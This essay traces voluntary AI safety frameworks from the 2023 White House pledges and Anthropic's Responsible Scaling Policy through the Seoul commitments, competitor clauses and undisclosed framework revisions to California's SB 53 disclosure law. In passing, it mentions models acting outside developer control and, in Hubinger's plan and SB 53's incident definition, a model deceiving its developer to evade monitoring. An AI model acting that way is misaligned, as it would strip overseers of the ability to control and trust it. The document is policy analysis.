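# How views on voluntary AI safety frameworks changed, from the 2023 pledges to mandated disclosure

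## The 2023 pledges, the first Responsible Scaling Policy and the dispute over them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks, how it will limit those risks, and when it will hold a model back. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or acting outside its developer's control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. For a while, people used "RSP" for any company's safety framework.

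The 2023 frameworks were voluntary, because no law required them and no regulator could punish a company for breaking one. They were also self-revisable, meaning a company could change its own framework without anyone else's consent. These properties are separate, since a law can require a company to publish a framework and still let the company rewrite it. Anthropic has rewritten its framework often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth version.

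People disagreed from the start about how much such a promise could be worth. Some were already asking for laws before any company published a framework, and the best-known supporters of RSPs wanted laws too.

### The White House commitments

The pledges came before the frameworks. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. They would have people inside and outside the company "red-team" their models, or try to make a model do harm before someone else does. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They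 would reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two promises, which were broader, were to research harms to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the pledges, limits promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. None of the eight promises specified a test result that would require a company to withhold a model.

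Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On the day of the first announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) had already pointed out in their Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies had a history of not honouring voluntary pledges. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledges and backed a licensing regime for highly capable models.

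Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of 16 signatories had met each one. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

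Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because with 11 zeros and no company meeting more than two of the three indicators, the average cannot exceed about 21%. Some of the high marks are also inflated. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half the companies passed by default because they made no audio or image models.

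A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and a company has decent reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they see the main design flaw as the lack of any mechanism to monitor the companies' public promises or tell the public what happened next. The wording made the problem worse, because four of the indicators come from a sentence in which companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to say what would count as failing. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company may have done the same things without them.

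### How a Responsible Scaling Policy works

The companies had promised to test their models but had not said what should happen if the results were bad. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were an attempt to fill that gap. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a small team that tests models for dangerous abilities and has been called METR since it became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. The team set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy.

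According to METR, a good RSP has five components. Limits are the observations about a model's abilities that would show that going further is, or might be, unsafe. Later writers call such a limit a capability threshold. Protections are the safeguards the developer needs to handle a model safely at a given level of ability. Evaluation covers the tests and how often the developer must run them to catch a dangerous ability early. The response component states whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready. Accountability covers how outsiders can verify all this and how the developer will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

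METR's main example is a future model that could help a would-be terrorist make biological weapons by guiding them through laboratory protocols that now take years of training to master. The developer would need to ensure that users, including its own staff, could not get the model's help with such weapons, either because the model refuses or because the company monitors and restricts its use. It would also need security strong enough that nobody could steal the weights and remove those restrictions.

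If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not release the model, even for use inside the company. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the existing weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. The reasoning is that restrictions on use do not help once someone else has a copy.

### What Anthropic promised in version 1.0

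Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023), the company placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

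Each level had "containment measures", which Anthropic needed in place to train or store a model, and "deployment measures", which it needed before anyone could use the model. These correspond to METR's distinction between theft and misuse. For ASL-3, containment required security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts had to have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

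Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both, whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) and every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with about a sixfold margin before the real danger point.

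If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were in place, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights while its executives considered deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

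In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It abandoned this position a year later in version 2.0.

Anthropic's board could change these promises after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect some of its directors. The board did not need the trust's consent, and nobody outside Anthropic had a vote. Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, wrote in October 2023 that this procedure was much better than nothing but that effective independent oversight would be even better.

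Version 1.0 stated one exception. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help in the defence. The company would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

METR's own advice was looser. It allowed a developer to include a provision to keep scaling if it believed the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, board and state authorities plainly that it was using the provision and that its scaling was no longer safe. This was an early form of what was later called a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals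 go ahead without similar ones.

### The case for RSPs

Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that wanted to keep scaling would have to compete to solve safety problems. People connected to Anthropic and METR made the argument more fully, and several of them disclosed that they had a stake in the outcome.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, set out a plan in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Companies first commit to stop when their models reach certain abilities. For a while the tests are fairly easy, because they need only show that a model *could* not do the dangerous thing even if it tried. Governments then see a working system and turn it into binding regulation for everyone. Eventually models become too capable for such tests to reassure anybody, and tests must instead show whether a model *would* do harm. Hubinger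 said nobody knew how to test for that. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for this test, which researchers would fill once they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Governments would make the test mandatory, and if researchers had not developed it in time, scaling would stop until they had.

The title is aimed at campaigners for an immediate pause. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask for that condition to go into the RSPs. Companies would also find it easier to sign up, since people give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. That is a good reason to expect companies to sign, but it also delays the real sacrifice until the models are worth far more, when a company would most want to get out of its promise.

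Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, well implemented, could perhaps cut the risk tenfold. In a published conversation with Oliver Habryka, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he found a fivefold reduction more plausible. Both figures are personal judgements with no calculation behind them, and Christiano's applies to an ideal policy that nobody had yet written. Christiano added that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction.

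Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more pessimistic about the danger but reached much the same conclusion. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on work to make general AI more capable. They did not, and he feared that a campaign for a pause might produce only a partial one, in which some countries stopped and researchers moved elsewhere, or the most cautious people dropped out and the rest continued. He called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" because they would require a pause only if dangerous abilities appeared, so people who thought the danger remote could accept them too.

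### Objections and replies

The most technical criticism came from Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies and studying how the nuclear industry handles risk. He compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and concluded that they started with the wrong step. An organisation following standard practice first decides how much risk it will tolerate, in terms of likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and keeps reducing it until the total is below that limit. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

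An RSP starts instead from abilities that a test can detect. Campos questioned one of METR's sample limits, a model that lets most people with any life-sciences degree do bioweapons development that only specialists could do before. He asked why the limit was most people, and whether one in ten would be acceptable. Those questions can't be answered without a stated tolerance for risk. He raised the same problem with Anthropic's use of "unlikely", which might mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several answers were above 1%. A poll of acquaintances is weak evidence for that figure, but his criticism of the method doesn't depend on it. He was right that Anthropic had defined its levels by what a model could do and had not said how much risk it was willing to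 impose.

Supporters mostly granted that the policies were incomplete. Christiano called Anthropic's tests extremely rough and preliminary. One defender replied to Campos that there was little dispute that the current RSPs were insufficient, and that the question was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier or harder to get. Campos also wanted regulation, so the two sides differed mainly on this question. He expected companies to push for a weak version and politicians to accept it, because it would seem to offer safety without slowing anything down. He proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a statement to each one that it should not become public policy.

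Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, shared the worry about false reassurance. He thought Anthropic's policy had no real "teeth" and only promised to answer the most important questions, those about ASL-4, later. He feared that this promise would placate critics and then never be kept. He also saw a conflict between using an RSP to describe honestly what a company expected to do and using it to bind the company, because a company that expects to be bound by its words will avoid committing to anything that matters. Greenblatt still thought a written policy was useful, since outsiders could argue with it and employees could point to it when they objected internally.

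Karnofsky answered the fear of false reassurance by arguing that if there is strong support for regulation beyond what companies want, politicians will treat the industry's rules as a minimum. Without that support, he argued, having conditional pauses in the industry's rules at all is a large gain. This is partly persuasive, but it leaves out the case Campos feared, in which support for regulation exists and the industry's rules use it up.

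Critics also pointed to competition, since an RSP does not stop a company that pauses alone from losing ground to rivals that carry on. Habryka doubted that any safety benchmark would hold up against billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure. One reply was METR's provision allowing a company to keep scaling if rivals rush ahead. Campos criticized this as the "white knight clause" and asked which company would not consider itself the good one. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it.

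Hubinger replied that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the remaining 20% charge ahead. He may be right, but his argument relies on government action, which implies that a voluntary RSP cannot by itself hold a company back for long. His plan therefore depends entirely on reaching its second step in time. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 saw no likely path to reasonable RSPs at 80% of companies if powerful AI was coming soon, and suggested that only RSPs enforced through regulation, probably international, could be "pauses done right". Another commenter replied that regulation had been part of the plan all along.

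Hubinger asked governments to make RSPs mandatory and, ideally, stricter than the companies' own. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

METR held this view too, though it had expressed it less plainly at first. In its original text, preserved in the forum post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. It listed state regulation among its longer-term hopes. After complaints from readers, METR revised the page on 26 October 2023. It replaced the "middle ground" wording with "broad appeal", and it no longer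 said that adopting an RSP signals that a developer "will in fact" notice danger and react, but that it signals how likely the developer is to do so. Near the top, METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

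## The Seoul commitments and the weakening of frameworks, 2024 to 2025

Hubinger's plan for RSPs depended on most of the leading companies adopting them, so that governments could turn a common practice into law. That looked achievable in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. By the end of 2025 most of the 16 had a framework, but the first companies to adopt one had loosened theirs.

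### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless they reduced them. They also promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples, monitor how close their models were to crossing them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They were to publish frameworks setting this out by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

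This went further than the White House pledges, which had not named any result that would require a company to withhold a model. But no regulator would oversee the commitments, and each company would choose its own thresholds. It could define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or "other relevant risk factors". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they told the public and gave their reasons.

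Several people who welcomed the pledge said it needed laws behind it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quoted Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety. He was pleased above all by the promise to halt dangerous models, but added that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the pledge helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Both men were already looking to regulation, as well as the companies' promises, before the frameworks ran into trouble.

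A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, was more mixed. It rated the pledge as about the best possible short of every company committing to a specific responsible scaling policy. It also said that OpenAI's existing framework was insufficient, that OpenAI was not yet complying with it, and that Google DeepMind's was "weak and unambitious". The Seoul text did not address the risks of companies using their own models internally. The main concern in the post was that hardly anyone read these documents closely, so a company could publish a nearly meaningless one and people might not notice.

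### Who delivered

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the signatories after the February deadline. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six of them received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the same results into six companies that had met the commitments, four that had met them in part and six that had fallen short.

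By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks: ten original signatories, plus Magic and NVIDIA. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were still not on the list, ten months after the deadline.

The central promise of the Seoul commitments covered halting both the development and the release of a model, but some signatories published frameworks that omitted one or both. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development, and Cohere had neither.

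*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Campos, who had criticized RSPs in 2023 for skipping the basics of risk management, co-wrote the paper and helped write the scheme behind its criteria, so the low scores partly reflect his earlier objection. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which makes it harder to blame the low scores on standards imported from other industries. No company reached even 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, the gap Campos had criticized in 2023.

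The reader who reviewed *RSPs are pauses done right* at the start of 2025 doubted Hubinger's plan, partly because even Anthropic had still not added requirements for ASL-4. The reviewer also doubted that American politics would produce durable rules, even if 80% of companies had good RSPs. The European Union's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer thought the EU might have too little leverage over technology companies to make it last.

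Hubinger replied that regulation had always been part of the plan, but did not address the forecast that it was unlikely to come in time. The reviewer still thought purely voluntary RSPs were useful if companies were open about the conditions under which they would go ahead without reasonable safety. By then, some companies were writing such conditions into their frameworks.

### Competitor clauses

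In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. It widened this exception in version 2.0 of its RSP, in October 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. Under the new wording, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that in that case its lower safeguards would add only a small amount of risk. If it did lower them, it promised to push for the US government to act to reduce the total risk.

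OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, in 2023. It added one in April 2025, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

- OpenAI judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
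- It publicly acknowledged the change.
- It kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI argued that a reckless rival would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The third condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, was there "to avoid a race to the bottom". It stops OpenAI from sinking to the rival's level, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet it with very weak ones. The first condition would then be almost the only real limit, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the first condition.

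*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". That is true of any framework that a company can revise itself, and it was true of OpenAI's before the company added the clause. But by adding the clause, OpenAI accepted in advance a reason to weaken its safeguards.

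Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models at six companies by October 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September, but said it could adjust security for a model whose abilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Meta's first framework defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so whether a model crosses a threshold depends on what other models can do. Microsoft and Amazon referred more loosely to what existing models or tools offered.

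These clauses make sense in principle. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second one may be a heavy burden and protect nobody. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know it was in this situation. It would have to establish that the other model was as capable, that its protections were weaker, and that lowering its own would not add to the total risk. Developers struggle to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether the model had reached the level that required them. A rival's protections may also look weaker than they are because it keeps some of them secret.

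The total risk can rise even if the company gets the comparison right. Williams and colleagues note that people could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone, and that some harms grow with the number of users. Their example of the second problem is damage to users' mental health, which fits these clauses poorly. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their argument that risk accumulates is stronger. Each company may accept a small increase in risk because a rival has already accepted one, and its own decision then becomes the baseline for the next company. They note that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

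The clauses have some merit, because a company that expects to match its rivals is more honest if it says so. Habryka had warned in 2023 that a company can't easily use one document both to predict its behaviour and to bind itself. Readers can see from the clauses that the promise to pause is weakest in a race, which is when critics had most wanted it to hold.

### Other changes by OpenAI and Anthropic

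In April 2025 OpenAI also changed its framework's rule for releasing models. The 2023 version allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Version 2 allowed the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Goldman and Kahn reported this as a move from releasing nothing above medium risk to considering high-risk models. That overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new label describes what the model can do before them. OpenAI replaced the fixed score with a judgement by company leaders. It kept a firm rule for the most dangerous level, "Critical", at which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

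OpenAI also stopped covering mass persuasion in its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that these risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed societal solutions. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon.

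Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some further training. Under a footnote in the new framework, if the original model did not reach the High threshold, fine-tuned versions will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote. He was also glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that nothing had strictly required it to.

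Anthropic made a narrower change in version 2.2 of its RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic presented the change as minor. Critics answered that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access, and so could not tell how much weaker the standard had become. The timing is what one would expect if Anthropic had adjusted the standard to what it could meet by the release, but it doesn't prove that. In Anthropic's favour, it applied the safeguards before it was certain that it had to.

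### How much of the change the companies disclosed

Adler's word "quietly" can be checked. Stelling and colleagues had found that some commitments weakened between versions, and had warned that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the companies' own accounts left out.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them. Zhu traced 710 commitments, counting any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, however weakly. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly the wording bound them, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For each material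 change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's announcement or list of changes would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes, and readers could not have identified 64% of them from the accounts. For 34%, the company had mentioned the general area, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, but not which commitment had changed or how. For the other 30%, the company had not mentioned even the general area.

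Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. By the stricter measure, companies failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The pattern was reversed in only one of the eight pairs, Anthropic's versions 1.0 and 2.0. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, because the people who write a list of changes may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

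The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, although a new commitment is not necessarily a strong one, and a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta in 2026. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they had been strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. Excluding those cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

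OpenAI's 2025 revision is among the most lopsided. Zhu counted 30 weakened commitments, two strengthened and ten new. OpenAI's list of twelve changes included the competitor clause but not the footnote on fine-tuned models, so Adler's "quietly" was fair about the footnote. The list also omitted a change to outside scrutiny. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In version 2 it said it would work with third-party evaluators if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing and if such testing was "available and feasible".

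Google DeepMind made one of its capability levels less specific when it revised its framework in September 2025. The level, which covers models that speed up AI research, had been defined as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but without the figure and the dates it is harder to tell when a model has reached this one. DeepMind's next revision, in 2026, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.

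xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Between February and August 2025 it weakened 17 commitments, strengthened ten and added seven. Among the weakened ones was a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards by trying to break them. xAI gave no public reason, so there is nothing for a critic to answer.

The study's main weakness is that no second person did the coding. Anthropic's Claude did the first round, other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputes. The AI coders often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but they agreed 94% of the time on whether it had pointed to the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Some of the coding is also debatable. For example, Zhu treats DeepMind's comparison with competitors as new in September 2025, but Williams and colleagues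 found an earlier and arguably broader one in the February version.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would do this almost automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, including the May 2025 revision, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

### Revising a promise and breaking one

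Nearly every case described so far is a revision rather than a breach, since a company breaches its framework only by acting against the text in force at the time. OpenAI did not violate its framework by adding a competitor clause, and neither did Anthropic by narrowing its security standard before it released Claude Opus 4. Frameworks that companies can revise themselves are hard to enforce, even through public embarrassment, because a company that sees a breach coming can usually avoid it by editing the document.

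The Seoul pledge complicates this, because no single company could rewrite it. The signatories had promised to explain changes to their approach publicly and give reasons. A vague explanation could satisfy that promise, since nobody had promised an itemized list, but it is much harder to see how xAI satisfied it with no explanation. On this reading, xAI was free to revise its framework but broke its word by not explaining the revisions.

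The best-known allegation of a breach concerns Google. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that reports a model's test results and limitations, until April. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, said this violated the transparency promised in Seoul. Google answered that the March release was experimental. The companies had set no deadline in Seoul for such reports, so the charge depends on whether "public transparency" requires a report by the day people can use the model.

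In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. She thought it was useful that companies shared their thinking on risk at all. But she said it was clear that "voluntary commitments only go so far", since companies were releasing models long before the promised documents, or without them.

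## The turn to mandated disclosure in California and the European Union

In August 2024, before Bogen made that remark, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have legally required developers of the largest AI models to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it but lets them decide most of its content. The European Union also lets companies write their own frameworks, but a regulator can decide that a framework is not good enough.

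### From SB 1047 to a narrower bill

Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that the bill would have required developers to safety-test models costing more than $100 million to train. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, developers would also have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had disclosed everything they knew about it.

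OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him opposing the bill and called the dangers "hypothetical".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. SB 53 met only his demand for evidence. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them and ignores where they are used. It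 differs from SB 1047 most in how much it demands of companies.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach it is named after to that report. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the California report's recommendations, and called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

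According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one version of the bill required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

### What SB 53 requires

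Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

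A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

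The framework must describe how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover standards and best practices, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the company's own use of its models, including the chance that a model evades oversight. The bill requires companies to address these topics, but according to another California State Assembly analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company with a very high threshold and weak safeguards could comply by describing both accurately.

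Large developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

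The law also forbids covered developers from materially misleading people about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from materially misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Breaking this rule, failing to publish or report as required, and failing to follow one's own framework each carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. These provisions go beyond mandated disclosure in the strict sense, because they make a company's promises enforceable for as long as it keeps them in its framework.

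Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Three of the four categories in this narrow definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. So are the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymized totals each year.

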